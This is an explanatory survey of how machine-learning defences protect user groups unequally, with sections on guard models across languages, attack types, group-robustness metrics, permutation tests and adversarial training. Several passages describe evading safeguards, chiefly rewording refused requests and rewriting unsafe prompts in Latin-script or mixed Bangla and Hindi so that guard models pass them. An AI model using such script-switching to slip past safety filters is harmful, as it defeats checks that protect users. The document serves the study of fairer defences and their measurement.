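# Unequal protection against attacks across user groups in machine-learning systems

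## Attacks, defences and what uneven protection means

Unequal protection in machine learning means that a system's defences against attack work better for some groups of people than for others. Most public-facing systems have defences, such as a filter that screens messages, a chatbot's training to decline dangerous requests, or a cap on how many requests one internet address may send. Developers usually judge a defence by its average performance across all users. That average can look good even when speakers of one language get far less protection than other users, or have their harmless messages blocked far more often.

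One example is Qwen3Guard, a guard model (a separate model that screens another model's inputs or outputs) that the Chinese company Alibaba released in 2025 for 119 languages and dialects. In *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026) tested its largest version on hateful statements without slurs, profanity or explicit insults, in eleven languages. The model missed 9% of the statements in English and about 24% on average across the languages. It missed 77% in Hindi typed in Latin letters, the form in which much informal Hindi appears online.

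The developer's headline figure does not show this. In the Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), the same model averages an F1 score of 85.0 out of 100 on harmful prompts in 40 languages. F1 combines the share of harmful cases that a filter catches with the share of its alarms that are right. The two results come from different tests and different settings. Qwen3Guard sorts text into safe, controversial and unsafe. For the 85.0 figure, the Qwen Team counted both "controversial" and "unsafe" as alarms, whereas Sabadin and colleagues counted only "unsafe". On the Qwen Team's own test, counting only "unsafe" lowers the score from 92.1 to 74.8 in English and from 88.4 to 43.5 in Arabic, which widens the gap from 4 points to 31. However, when Sabadin and colleagues tried the stricter setting on the smallest version, the model flagged 78–85% of the harmless test cases in ten of the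 eleven languages.

The Hindi figure needs some care. The 140 or so hateful statements in each language come from only about 20 templates, and the Qwen Team designed the model to judge exchanges with a chatbot, not hate speech. The test's three authors also all have ties to a company that develops harm-detection systems. But the gap between the best and worst of the eleven languages was 69 points, and chance alone would produce a gap of about 24. An ordinary toxicity classifier missed only 19% of the same Hindi statements, so software can read the text.

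### Attacks and the defences against them

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) sets out a common vocabulary of attacks for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In an "evasion" attack, an attacker alters an image or a text so that a classifier gets it wrong, often in ways a person would barely notice, if at all. Researchers have done this with stickers on a road sign and with printed spectacle frames that fool face recognition. The main defence is adversarial training, in which developers generate altered inputs and train the model on them with the correct labels. This usually reduces accuracy somewhat on ordinary inputs.

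A user may start by openly asking a chatbot for help with a crime or a weapon and, if it declines, reword the request to get past the safeguard. Developers respond with refusal training, which teaches the language model itself to decline, and with guard models, which check the chatbot's inputs and outputs.

Poisoning happens earlier, during training. The attacker plants or alters training examples. In federated learning, where many participants train one model and send their updates to a central server, a malicious participant can also send corrupt updates. The defence against this is robust aggregation, in which the server combines the updates in a way that stops a few bad ones from steering the result.

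Privacy attacks use a trained model to learn about its training data. The most important one here is membership inference, in which an attacker works out whether a particular person's record was in that data. This is damaging if, say, everyone in the data had the same disease. Differential privacy puts a mathematical limit on how much any one record can change the model, usually by adding noise.

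NIST also classes forged identities as evasion, but they require a different defence, such as detectors of faked faces and voices. In the second half of 2020, ID.me, a face recognition service that several US states used to check benefit claimants, found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its checks. People wore masks, used deepfakes (synthetic images or video of a face) or held up pictures of somebody else to claim unemployment benefits fraudulently.

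Automated abuse is cruder than these attacks. A program sends requests faster than a person could, to spread spam, overload the service or copy the model behind it by recording its answers. Operators respond by limiting the rate of requests and blocking the internet addresses they come from.

### Attacker, user and person harmed

Discussions of unequal protection often confuse three roles: the attacker, who tries to defeat a defence; the user, who relies on the system for ordinary purposes; and the person harmed when the defence fails. One person can hold two of these roles. Somebody in distress who asks a chatbot about methods of suicide is both a user and the person at risk, but not an attacker. In the ID.me frauds, the attackers posed as users. Public funds lost money, and any stricter checks that followed could also harm honest claimants.

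Bangla shows why the roles matter. Roughly 250 million people speak it, and online they write it in its own script, in Latin letters, or mixed with English, Hindi or Urdu. Kabir, Tariquzzaman and colleagues (2026), in *BanglaShield*, rendered the same prompts in all three forms and ran them through several models. PolyGuard, a guard model for 17 languages that do not include Bangla, passed 33% of the unsafe prompts in Bangla script and 60% in Latin letters. Six general-purpose language models all flagged a request for help with disposing of a corpse when it was in Bangla script. Five of the six judged it safe in the mixed form. (Latin letters are not a master key. Another guard model, Llama Guard 3, passed slightly fewer unsafe prompts that way, 52% against 57%.)

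This weakness can hurt Bangla speakers who meet abuse or dangerous advice in the spelling they use every day. Attackers who know no Bangla can exploit it too. Kabir and colleagues produced their Latin-letter prompts with a translation model instructed to change only the script, and anyone else can do the same. The people harmed may then live anywhere and speak any language, so a weak safeguard in Bangla is not a problem for Bangla speakers alone. It would also be a mistake to treat everyone who writes Bangla in Latin letters as a suspect.

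### Under-protection and over-blocking

A group suffers under-protection when attacks that target it, or that use its language, accounts or data, succeed more often than they do for other groups. It suffers over-blocking when a defence stops its harmless activity more often than other groups' harmless activity. The miss rate measures under-protection and is the share of harmful cases or attacks that a defence lets through. The false-positive rate measures over-blocking and is the share of harmless cases that a defence flags or blocks.

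Accuracy, the share of all cases that a system judges correctly, is a poor substitute for either because harmful cases are usually rare. In *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026) had native speakers label 540,000 tweets from one day in September 2022. They estimated that, averaged across eight languages, 0.29% were hateful. A filter that flagged nothing would have been about 99.7% accurate.

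*Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) collected the disclosures that eight large platforms made under the European Union's Digital Services Act for the second half of 2025. Facebook reported an accuracy that rounds to 100% for its automated moderation, but its recall, the share of harmful cases caught, was 52%, so it missed 48%. YouTube reported 98.9% accuracy for user content and 0.15% recall, which, taken literally, means its system missed nearly every harmful case. Such a low figure may reflect how the company calculated recall more than how the system performed, and the disclosures in general were full of inconsistencies. Still, the accuracy figure alone would not have raised any questions.

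The two failures can occur separately or together. In the invented counts below, Groups A and B each send 1,000 harmless messages, and attackers send each group 100 abusive ones.

| Filter | Abuse missed, A | Abuse missed, B | Harmless blocked, A | Harmless blocked, B | What B suffers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 20 | 20 | Neither |
| 2 | 10 | 40 | 20 | 20 | Under-protection |
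| 3 | 10 | 10 | 20 | 80 | Over-blocking |
| 4 | 10 | 40 | 20 | 80 | Both |

Suppose that A accounts for nine-tenths of both harmless and abusive traffic. Filter 4 then has an overall miss rate of 13% and a false-positive rate of 2.6%, compared with 10% and 2% for filter 1. These averages differ only slightly, although filter 4's miss rate and false-positive rate are both four times as high for B as for A.

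Hindi speakers who type in Latin letters resemble group B under filter 2. Qwen3Guard's largest version missed most of the hate in their test set but flagged only 20% of the harmless look-alikes (such as counter-speech that quotes an insult), the lowest share of any language. An audit that counted only false positives would have ranked them as the best-treated of the eleven groups. Arabic under PolyGuard is closer to filter 4. Sabadin and colleagues found that the model flagged 69% of harmless Arabic cases, more than in any other language, and missed 16% of the implicit hate, nearly three times its miss rate in any other language except Hindi. The over-blocking result is uncertain because the false-positive rates differed by 12 points between the best and worst languages, about what chance would produce.

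Wrongful blocking is common in absolute terms. According to the European Commission, users have appealed 165 million moderation decisions through platforms' internal complaint systems since the Digital Services Act began to apply, and the platforms reversed 30% of them. However, people who appeal are not a random sample, and the total does not show which groups the mistakes affected.

### Output classes and user groups

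Much of the research on uneven robustness compares output classes rather than user groups. An output class is a label that a classifier can assign, such as "cat" or "truck". A user group is a set of people who share a trait such as language, dialect, sex, skin tone, region or type of internet connection.

Differences in robustness between labels are easily confused with differences between groups of people because the same mathematics applies to both. *Fairness Through Robustness* (Nanda, Dooley and colleagues, 2021) splits a dataset by label or by a trait such as race or sex, then checks whether one part lies closer to the classifier's decision boundary, the line where its answer flips. The closer an input is to that line, the smaller the alteration an attacker needs. In the paper's toy example, round points and crosses represent two groups, and each group includes points with different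 labels, much as each race or sex does in a collection of faces. An attacker who can move each point by a fixed distance can flip 70% of the round points but only 30% of the crosses under one classifier, and 30% of each under another. Both classifiers label every unaltered point correctly, so comparing their accuracy would not reveal this difference.

The paper then describes a model trained on UTKFace, a set of real face photographs, to predict a person's age band. In one example, an alteration changed the model's answer for a photograph labelled black and female, while one of the same size left the answer unchanged for a photograph labelled white and male. The age bands are the output classes, and race and sex define the user groups. The paper also reports tests on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures of animals and vehicles, where only the classes can be compared. A network that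 is easier to fool about cats than about trucks has an uneven defence, but that alone doesn't make any person worse off.

Class results can still be useful, since whatever makes one label easy to attack might also make one group of people easy to attack, but checking this takes data about people. Classes and groups occasionally coincide, as in the UTKFace task, where the age-band labels also define groups of people. More often they differ. For example, a typical guard model has two output classes, safe and unsafe, and messages from every language community fall into both.

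### Where the differences come from

Shortage of data is the most familiar cause, and its effect can be drastic. Chinese and English make up nearly half of Qwen3Guard's training data, while languages outside the thirteen largest together make up less than 6%. WildGuard, an earlier guard model trained on English, scored 93.9 in English and 17.3 in Arabic on the Qwen Team's multilingual test. But the amount of safety data cannot be the whole explanation. Arabic has a larger share of Qwen3Guard's training data than Spanish (4.7% against 2.7%), yet the largest version missed 63% of the implicit hate in Arabic and 9% in Spanish. Tonneau and colleagues likewise found that automated detection was particularly poor in non-European languages, but also worse in English than in several other European languages.

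Cases from some groups are harder for a defence to classify because the groups' harmless behaviour resembles what the defence is designed to detect. For example, members of a group may use a slur affectionately among themselves.

Using a single threshold for everyone can do harm even when the threshold looks neutral. The toxicity classifier that Sabadin and colleagues tested scores each text from 0 to 1 and flags it at 0.5. Harmless text typically scored 0.03 in French and 0.83 in Portuguese. At that threshold, the classifier missed 54% of the implicit hate in French and 25% in Portuguese, and it flagged a larger share of harmless text in Portuguese than in French.

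Many households may share one internet address, so blocking or rate-limiting that address because one household misbehaves also restricts the others. Defences against poisoning can also affect innocent users, because they often discard or discount data that looks unlike the rest, which can include honest data from a small group.

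## Measuring robustness and fairness together

Researchers have mostly tested robustness and fairness separately. Robustness tests report how often attacks succeed on average, and fairness tests compare groups' error rates on unaltered inputs. Neither test can replace the other, and improving one result can worsen the other. Tran, Zhu and colleagues (2022) found in *Fairness Increases Adversarial Vulnerability* that making an image classifier fairer can also make it easier to attack. They traced the effect to how far each group's inputs lie from the decision boundary. An audit of unequal protection therefore has to measure how often attacks succeed in each group.

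### Robust error in each group

The basic quantity is robust error, the share of inputs on which an attacker can make the classifier wrong with a permitted alteration. It includes inputs that the classifier gets wrong anyway. For a classifier f, an input x with correct label y, an alteration δ and a size limit ε, the robust error of group g is

R(g) = Pr[ some δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε gives f(x + δ) ≠ y, given that x belongs to g ]

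Each robustness result applies to a specific attack limit, ε. In many image tests ε is 8/255, which lets the attacker change each colour value by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. A different limit can change how the groups rank.

*To be Robust or to be Fair* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2020) splits robust error into standard error and boundary error. Standard error is the share of inputs that the classifier gets wrong without any attack, and boundary error is the share that it gets right until somebody alters them. Suppose group C has a standard error of 5% and a boundary error of 19%, while group D has 20% and 4%. Both have a robust error of 24%, but C needs a better defence, while D mainly needs a more accurate classifier.

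Some papers instead report an attack success rate, which can lead to a different conclusion. Rivas and Frank (2026), in *Robustness Within a Fairness Budget*, calculate this rate using only inputs that the classifier got right before the attack. Attacks then succeed 20% of the time against C (19 out of 95) and 5% of the time against D (4 out of 80), a fourfold difference between groups that tied on the previous measure.

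In practice, testers run particular attacks, which may miss alterations that would have worked, so the true robust error may be higher than the measured one. If an attack misses more of these alterations for one group than for another, part of the measured difference between the groups comes from the attack.

### Five ways to compare groups

Xu and colleagues proposed a condition called equalized robustness, which requires the robust error R(y) on examples with correct label y to be approximately equal to the overall robust error R, for every y. Replacing the label y with a user group g gives the same condition for groups of people.

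Equalized robustness doesn't measure how well protected anyone is. In Xu and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, the undefended network had a robust error of 100% in every class, so it satisfied equalized robustness while offering no protection. Adversarial training cut robust error to about 83% for cats and 34% for cars, which made both classes safer but widened the gap between them from 0 to 48 points. Xu and colleagues therefore use a training method that minimises overall robust error while limiting how far any class's error may exceed the average.

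The other common measures each reduce a list of group results to one number. Writing r(g) = 1 − R(g) for a group's robust accuracy, K for the number of groups and r̄ for their average, they are

gap = max R(g) − min R(g)

worst-group robustness = min r(g)

Gini coefficient = Σ |r(i) − r(j)| / (2K² r̄), summed over all ordered pairs of groups i and j

The Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality, can also measure how unequally protection is spread across user groups. It is 0 when every group has the same protection and approaches 1 as a few groups hold nearly all of it. The hypothetical models below show how easily the measures can give conflicting results.

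| Model | Robust accuracy of four groups (%) | Average | Gap | Worst group | Gini |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 90, 90, 90, 50 | 80 | 40 | 50 | 0.094 |
| 2 | 90, 50, 50, 50 | 60 | 40 | 50 | 0.125 |
| 3 | 45, 45, 45, 25 | 40 | 20 | 25 | 0.094 |
| 4 | 20, 20, 20, 20 | 20 | 0 | 20 | 0 |

The gap uses only the two extremes, so it cannot distinguish model 1, where one group has weaker protection, from model 2, where three do. The Gini coefficient distinguishes them, but it is a relative measure, so model 3 has the same Gini as model 1 despite giving every group half the protection. Model 4 scores best on both measures but protects no group well. Worst-group robustness reveals model 4's weak protection, but it does not reflect how well the other groups are protected. A model with 51% robustness for every group would score higher than model 1 on this measure, although three groups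 would lose 39 percentage points each. Closing a gap by making better-served groups worse off in this way is called levelling down.

Worst-group figures can also be a poor measure of progress, because the worst group can change. Marchenko and Somov (2026), in *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific*, compared instructions for a language model that classified toxic comments in six languages. They measured ordinary accuracy, not accuracy under attack, but the arithmetic is the same. One new instruction raised accuracy in Amharic, initially the lowest-scoring language, by 6.1 points. German then became the lowest, so the worst-group figure rose by only 2.4 points, which was not statistically significant. Anyone tracking only that figure would have missed the improvement for Amharic speakers. Marchenko and Somov recorded the gain for the initially worst group separately. They also tried averaging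 the worst quarter of groups, which is less noisy than using only the lowest.

Each of these measures depends on the choice of groups and the type of error counted. A model can treat men and women alike and still fail one racial group. Rivas and Frank prove that equality on one fairness measure does not determine which group does better on another.

### Robustness bias

Nanda and colleagues gave an early statement of the problem in 2021. They called a significant difference between groups in distance from the decision boundary "robustness bias". Measuring distance avoids committing to a single size limit ε. For every distance τ, they calculate the share of a group's inputs that the classifier gets right and that lie more than τ from the nearest boundary. Plotted against τ, this share gives a falling curve, and the area under it summarises the group's safety over all attack sizes. Their score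 is

σ(g) = [area(g) − area(everyone else)] / area(everyone else)

A negative score means the group is easier to attack than the rest. At τ = 0 the curve equals the group's ordinary accuracy, so a group can also score badly because the classifier makes more mistakes on it. It helps to see the ordinary error rate alongside the score, as with robust error.

The distance from an input to the decision boundary has an exact formula in logistic regression, a simple model with straight boundaries. A deep network's boundary is too irregular for that, so Nanda and colleagues estimated upper and lower bounds on the distance. For the upper bound, they ran two attacks, DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner, which search for a small alteration to the input that changes the classifier's answer. The true distance can be no larger than the alteration an attack finds. For the lower bound, they used randomized smoothing,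 which averages a classifier's answers over many noisy copies of an input and gives a radius within which the averaged answer will, with high probability, stay the same. Strictly, that radius applies to the smoothed classifier, not the original.

They applied these methods to CIFAR-10, to two versions of the larger object set CIFAR-100, and to two sets of face photographs, Adience and UTKFace. These gave 151 groups, at least 130 of them output classes such as "cat". On UTKFace, photographs labelled black were less robust than the rest in every network tested, and photographs labelled Asian were more robust. On Adience, robustness barely differed by sex. Some age bands were more robust than average in one network and less robust in another, so both the data and the model matter. Networks previously trained on a general image collection already showed differences after a single pass through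 the face data, which suggests that some of the bias came from the earlier training. Adding a penalty for unequal distances during training reduced the differences.

On logistic regression, where the exact answer was available, each attack correctly estimated the direction of the disparity for 125 of the 151 groups (83%). Randomized smoothing did so for 101 (67%), and guessing would be right about half the time. In the deep networks, the two attacks agreed with each other on direction in 94% of comparisons, but on CIFAR-100 they agreed with smoothing only 54% of the time. The finding about race on UTKFace is more reliable because all three methods agreed on its direction. But agreement on direction is little evidence that the estimated size is accurate, and most of these comparisons involve objects rather than people.

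### A certified score for each class

*GF-Score* (Shah, Visavadiya and Padala, 2026) measures inequality without running any attacks. It uses an existing "certified" score, which aims to guarantee a minimum level of robustness against any attack, including future ones. For each input, the calculation subtracts the classifier's confidence in the strongest wrong label from its confidence in the correct label, replaces negative results with zero, and multiplies by √(π/2), about 1.25. The result is a lower limit on the size of alteration that could change the classifier's answer, provided the method's image generator resembles the real data closely enough.

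Averaging over all inputs gives the overall score. Shah and colleagues average within each output class instead, and the class scores, weighted by class size, add back up to the overall score exactly. They then calculate the range between the best and worst class, the Gini coefficient, the worst class's score, and a penalised score, which is the average minus half the range. (The half is a choice, and a developer who cares more about inequality could subtract more.)

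The evaluation covered 22 publicly available robust models, 17 trained on CIFAR-10 and 5 on ImageNet, a collection with 1,000 classes. "Cat" was the weakest class in 13 of the 17 CIFAR-10 models (76%) and "dog" in the other four, while "automobile" was the strongest in ten. The models came from several different training methods, so the pattern probably comes from the pictures, in which cats and dogs look alike. Two ImageNet models had a worst-class score of 0.000. Under the penalised score, one CIFAR-10 model fell from second place to fifth.

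Shah and colleagues also report that more robust models tend to be more unequal. This is true when inequality is measured by the range, but by the Gini coefficient the more robust models tend to be more equal. In their figures for the 17 CIFAR-10 models, the overall score has a rank correlation of about 0.9 with the range and about −0.8 with the Gini coefficient. The five ImageNet models show the same reversal.

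Two of the CIFAR-10 models show why. The model with the smallest range, 0.11, has class scores from 0.05 to 0.16. The model with the highest overall score has a range of 0.32, but its class scores run from 0.34 to 0.65, so its worst class has twice the certified robustness of the other model's best class. If all of a model's class scores are low, its range must be small. These results do not show that robustness has to come at the expense of equality, and none of them concern groups of people.

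The scores also depend on how confident a model is, which a "temperature" setting can change. Before Shah and colleagues adjusted that setting, their CIFAR-10 ranking matched a ranking by accuracy under real attacks only moderately (a correlation of 0.66, against 0.87 afterwards). The inequality figures above come from the unadjusted scores. By their formula, sampling error with 1,000 images per class could also shift the range by about 0.14 in either direction. This bound is cautious, but three of the 17 models have ranges smaller than it.

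### Gaps that appear by chance

The measured difference between the best and worst groups is almost always positive, even when the system serves all groups equally well. Sabadin and colleagues simulated groups that all had a true error rate of 10% and recorded the average gap a tester would see. With ten groups and 100 cases per group, this gap was 9.2 percentage points.

| Groups compared | 50 cases each | 100 cases each | 200 cases each | 400 cases each | 800 cases each |
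| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 4.7 | 3.4 | 2.4 | 1.7 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 9.7 | 6.9 | 4.9 | 3.5 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 12.9 | 9.2 | 6.5 | 4.6 | 3.3 |
| 20 | 15.5 | 11.1 | 7.9 | 5.6 | 4.0 |

If a group has a true error rate p and is tested on n cases, its measured rate typically differs from the true rate by about √(p(1 − p)/n), the standard error. For p = 10% and n = 100, that is 3 percentage points. If ten groups all have this true error rate and 100 cases each, their highest and lowest measured rates will differ on average by about 3.08 standard errors, or 9.2 points, by chance alone. The expected gap grows with the number of groups, and halving it takes four times as many cases per group.

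Chance often produces larger gaps between groups in robustness tests, because error rates under attack can be near 50%, where chance variation is largest. At that rate, ten equally protected groups of 100 would show an average gap of about 15 points between the highest and lowest error rates. But some published gaps are far too large to be due to chance. With 1,000 test images per class, chance would produce a gap of about 5 points across the ten classes of CIFAR-10, and Xu and colleagues found a gap of 48 points.

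Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, examined six measures of inequality between groups, including the ratio of best to worst and the variance, and found that all six overstate the true differences on average. The overstatement is worst when some groups are small, and it can make comparisons misleading. If a developer divides the same users into 15 groups by age and 40 by language, the model will tend to look more unequal by language even if the true spread is identical.

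Choosing the best of many candidate systems also makes the results depend more on luck. When Marchenko and Somov compared 36 instructions for classifying toxic comments that mention different identity groups, the best one improved worst-group accuracy by 1.9 points. If none had been better than the original, the best result would still have shown an average gain of 2.7 points by chance. In another of their tests, dividing the same examples into ten random groups reduced the number of statistically significant gains from 17 to zero, although the effect size stayed the same.

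### Why the bootstrap fails

The bootstrap is the usual way to put a margin of error on a statistic that has no simple formula for one. The tester draws a new sample of the same size from the existing data, allowing repeats, and recalculates the statistic. After a few thousand rounds, the middle 95% of the results serves as the 95% confidence interval.

The bootstrap has two problems when applied to a gap between groups. The gap is a maximum minus a minimum, so it cannot be negative, and when the true gap is zero the resampled gaps are all zero or larger. Resampling also adds random error to data that already contain some. In the example with ten equal groups of 100, where the true gap is zero, each group's measured rate has a standard error of 3 points. Resampling raises that error to about 4.2 points and the average gap from 9 points to about 13.

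In Sabadin and colleagues' simulations, the bootstrap interval should have contained the true gap 95% of the time. It never did when the true gap was zero, and it did 64–76% of the time when the true gap was 10 points.

Lum and colleagues propose a correction for one measure, the variance between groups. On average, the observed variance equals the true variance plus the groups' average squared standard error. Subtracting an estimate of that extra term corrects a single measurement. Bootstrap resampling adds noise to the sampling noise already in the data, so they subtract an estimate of both and call the result the "double-corrected" variance. They tested it on 5,000 simulated people in 100 groups. When all the groups had equal true performance, ordinary bootstrap intervals never contained the true variance, while double-corrected intervals did more than 99% of the time. When true performance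 differed, ordinary intervals contained the true variance 10–15% of the time and double-corrected intervals 93–95% of the time.

They also tested it on the Adult Income data, a standard set of US census records, using a model that predicts who earns more than $50,000 a year. The ordinary variance indicated clear differences between racial groups and between age groups in how many high earners the model identified, but the double-corrected intervals included zero. The smallest age group made up only 0.1% of the test data, or about 15 people. The data are therefore not enough to tell whether the model treats these groups differently.

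The variance does not identify the group at the bottom, however. For that, auditors still need the gap and a way to judge it.

### The permutation test

A permutation test asks how large a gap would arise if group membership made no difference. For the miss rates of a filter it works like this:

1. Calculate each group's miss rate on harmful cases, and the gap between the highest and lowest.
2. Put all the outcomes ("caught" or "missed") into one pool, without their group labels.
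3. Shuffle the pool and deal the outcomes back out, giving each group as many cases as it had before.
4. Calculate the gap again.
5. Repeat the shuffle several thousand times.

The average of the shuffled gaps is the gap to expect if the system served all groups equally. The p-value is the share of shuffled gaps at least as large as the real one, and a small p-value means chance is a poor explanation for the real gap. With ten groups of 100 and an overall miss rate of 10%, the real gap would have to exceed roughly 13 percentage points for the p-value to fall below 0.05.

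A permutation test that shuffles whole records between groups can report unfairness too often when the groups have different shares of positive cases. In *Evaluating Fairness Using Permutation Tests*, DiCiccio, Vasudevan and colleagues (2020) simulated two groups of 200 people and a classifier that was right 90% of the time for both. Four-fifths of one group were positive cases, compared with one-fifth of the other. The test wrongly found a difference in miss rates 12% of the time instead of the intended 5%. One group had only about 40 positive cases, so its miss rate was much noisier than those of the shuffled groups, which had roughly equal numbers of positives.

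One remedy is to shuffle positive and negative cases separately, as the steps above do by using only harmful cases. Another is to divide each difference by its own standard error before comparing it with the shuffled ones, which reduced the false-alarm rate to 4.9% in DiCiccio and colleagues' simulation. A bootstrap of the same data had a false-alarm rate of 10.8%.

Similar cases need to be shuffled together. Test sets often contain many sentences built from one template, and a filter that misses one will probably miss the others. Sabadin and colleagues therefore shuffled whole templates when they applied the method to five moderation systems. For hateful statements without slurs, this made the gap expected by chance about 1.7 times as large as it would have been with independent cases. Adding more sentences from the same 20 or so templates would not have reduced that gap much.

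### How many cases are enough

Sabadin and colleagues calculate that, with a baseline error rate of 10%, about 200 cases per group give an 80% chance of detecting one group that does 10 percentage points worse than the others. Detecting a 5-point shortfall takes about 800 cases per group. The 200-case figure is much the same for 5, 10 or 20 groups.

These numbers apply to each comparison separately. A test of ten languages, two kinds of error and three kinds of harm has 60 combinations, so it needs about 12,000 cases to find 10-point shortfalls and 48,000 to find 5-point ones. It needs even more if the cases are clustered.

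Many groups will never have that many. In *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026), the same artificial gap of 0.15 passed a significance test in about 9% of runs when the group had 5 cases and in about 95% when it had 120. In *KAISEN* (2026), an audit of models that predict disease, the largest gaps had the weakest evidence, and 12 of the 15 comparisons tested had too little data to reliably detect a gap as large as the one observed. The smallest racial group had about nine patients with the disease.

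A result that is not statistically significant may mean that the groups fare equally or that the sample was too small to reveal a difference, and a report should make clear which. Dropping small groups from the analysis hides the people most likely to be overlooked. When a group is too small for a conclusive test, *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* recommends using other evidence, such as which features the system uses, how the group's trait could influence its decisions, and documented practice. With very large samples, even a trivial gap becomes statistically significant, so a report should consider the size of a gap as well as its p-value.

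### What an honest report contains

Sabadin and colleagues combine these points in a reporting protocol for harm-detection systems. It calls for test cases that native speakers wrote or checked, with harmless counterparts that closely resemble the harmful ones. It also requires separate tests for mixed languages and for harm expressed without offensive words. Testers should report who labelled the cases, keep the cases out of training data and refresh them regularly.

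Their protocol covers the central figures below. The attack settings, the split of robust error and the smallest detectable gap follow from the other work above. For each kind of error, a report would give:

- the system's version and threshold, and for attacks the method and size limit;
- each group's error rate, its number of cases and a 95% interval (the Wilson interval suits small samples and rates near zero);
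- for altered inputs, each group's standard error and boundary error as well as the total;
- for filters, how well the system ranks harmful cases above harmless look-alikes at any threshold, compared with native speakers' accuracy on the same cases;
- the observed gap between the best-served and worst-served groups;
- the gap expected under equal service, the excess over it and the permutation p-value, or the double-corrected variance if the spread across all groups matters more than the extremes;
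- the worst-served group's error rate, with its interval;
- the smallest gap that the test could reliably detect, and the names of any groups too small to judge.

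## Why adversarial training protects some groups less

Adversarial training makes every class of image harder to attack, but helps some far more than others. Most of the evidence is about output classes, and how far it applies to groups of people depends on how those groups are spread across the classes.

### The training loop

Ordinary training adjusts a model's parameters θ to reduce its loss L, a number that is large when the model gives the correct label little confidence. Adversarial training instead reduces the loss on the most damaging alteration that the attacker is allowed to make to each of the n training examples:

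min over θ of (1/n) Σᵢ [ max over ‖δᵢ‖ ≤ ε of L( f_θ(xᵢ + δᵢ), yᵢ ) ]

The inner maximum is the attacker's problem and the outer minimum is the developer's. Neither has an exact solution for a deep network, so developers approximate both in a loop. The usual version is called PGD training, after the attack it uses (projected gradient descent). With the settings in Zhi, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Fair Class-wise Robustness*, it works like this:

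1. Take a batch of 128 labelled images and add a little random noise to each.
2. Calculate whether raising each colour value slightly would raise or lower the loss.
3. Change every colour value by 2/255 in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Move any value that is now more than 8/255 from the original back to that limit.
5. Go through steps 2 to 4 ten times in all.
6. Adjust the model's parameters to reduce its average loss on the altered images, using the correct labels.
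7. Take the next batch, and go through the whole training set 100 times.

The inequality arises at step 6, because the average counts every image equally and doesn't measure how evenly protection is spread. If a change to the model helps with cars more than it hurts with cats, training will favour it.

A popular variant called TRADES splits the loss into two parts, the error on the original image and the difference between the model's outputs for the original and altered versions. The developer chooses how heavily to weight the second part.

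### The CIFAR-10 experiment

Xu and colleagues compared ordinary and PGD training on CIFAR-10, which has the same number of pictures in every class. All figures in the table are percentages.

| Class | Ordinary error, ordinary training | Ordinary error, PGD training | Robust error, ordinary training | Robust error, PGD training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cat | 11.3 | 34.8 | 100 | 82.7 |
| Dog | 10.0 | 26.9 | 100 | 66.4 |
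| Ship | 3.5 | 6.4 | 100 | 40.8 |
| Car | 1.8 | 6.1 | 100 | 34.3 |

PGD training left cat pictures much easier to attack than car pictures. It also raised the error on unaltered cat pictures by 23.5 points, compared with 4.3 points for cars. After training, the model misclassified 34.8% of unaltered cat pictures and 6.1% of unaltered car pictures. This difference accounts for more than half of the 48-point gap in robust error between the two classes.

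The pattern appears in more than one network and dataset. Xu and colleagues found similar results with a larger network, with photographs of house numbers (the SVHN dataset), with a different limit on the attacker, and with randomized smoothing. Zhi and colleagues later measured a robust accuracy of 71.9% for ships and 21.2% for cats.

Zhi and colleagues attribute the gap to resemblance between classes. To a network, cats resemble dogs, deer and birds, so a small alteration is enough to make it mistake one for another. Sun, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Robust Fairness via Balance Adversarial Training*, tested a similar idea by removing classes and retraining. When they removed birds, cats, deer and dogs, the worst class's robust error fell from 81% to 49%, and the average fell from 53% to 36%. Removing four of the easier classes instead left the worst class at 81%. So the size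 of the gap depends on which classes a model has to tell apart as well as on how developers train it.

### The two-Gaussian theorem

Resemblance between classes explains why some are hard to classify, but not why adversarial training would widen the gap. Xu and colleagues proved that adversarial training does widen it in a simple case with two normally distributed (Gaussian) classes, one more spread out than the other.

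A one-dimensional example with two equally common classes shows the mechanism. The hard class is centred at +2 with a standard deviation of 2, and the easy class is centred at −2 with a standard deviation of 1. The classifier picks a threshold t and assigns every point above it to the hard class. The attacker can move any point by 0.5.

An ordinary classifier minimises its average error by placing t where the two bell curves have the same height. Writing φ for the standard bell curve, this means

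½ φ((t − 2)/2) = φ(t + 2), which simplifies to 3t² + 20t + 12 = 8 ln 2, so t ≈ −0.34

The attacker's best move is to push each point 0.5 towards the other class. To a classifier trained against this attack, the centres might as well be at +1.5 and −1.5. The condition becomes

3t² + 15t + 6.75 = 8 ln 2, so t ≈ −0.08

The robust threshold is closer to the hard class than the ordinary threshold is. With the ordinary threshold, the attacker succeeds against any hard-class point below a cut-off of −0.34 + 0.5 = 0.16, which is 0.92 standard deviations below that class's centre, and 17.9% of the class lies below it. The robust threshold raises the cut-off to 0.42, or 0.79 standard deviations below the centre, and the share to 21.5%. For the easy class, the cut-off moves from 1.16 standard deviations above the centre to 1.42.

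| Classifier | Threshold | Robust error, hard class | Robust error, easy class | Average robust error | Ordinary error, hard class | Ordinary error, easy class |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | −0.34 | 17.9% | 12.3% | 15.1% | 12.1% | 4.8% |
| Robust | −0.08 | 21.5% | 7.8% | 14.6% | 14.9% | 2.8% |

The average robust error improves by half a point, while the gap between the classes grows from about 6 points to about 14. This happens because the easy class's examples are clustered more tightly. Moving the ordinary threshold 0.1 to the right protects another 1.9% of the easy class from attack but exposes another 1.3% of the hard class. Minimising the average error therefore moves the threshold right until the gain and the loss are equal.

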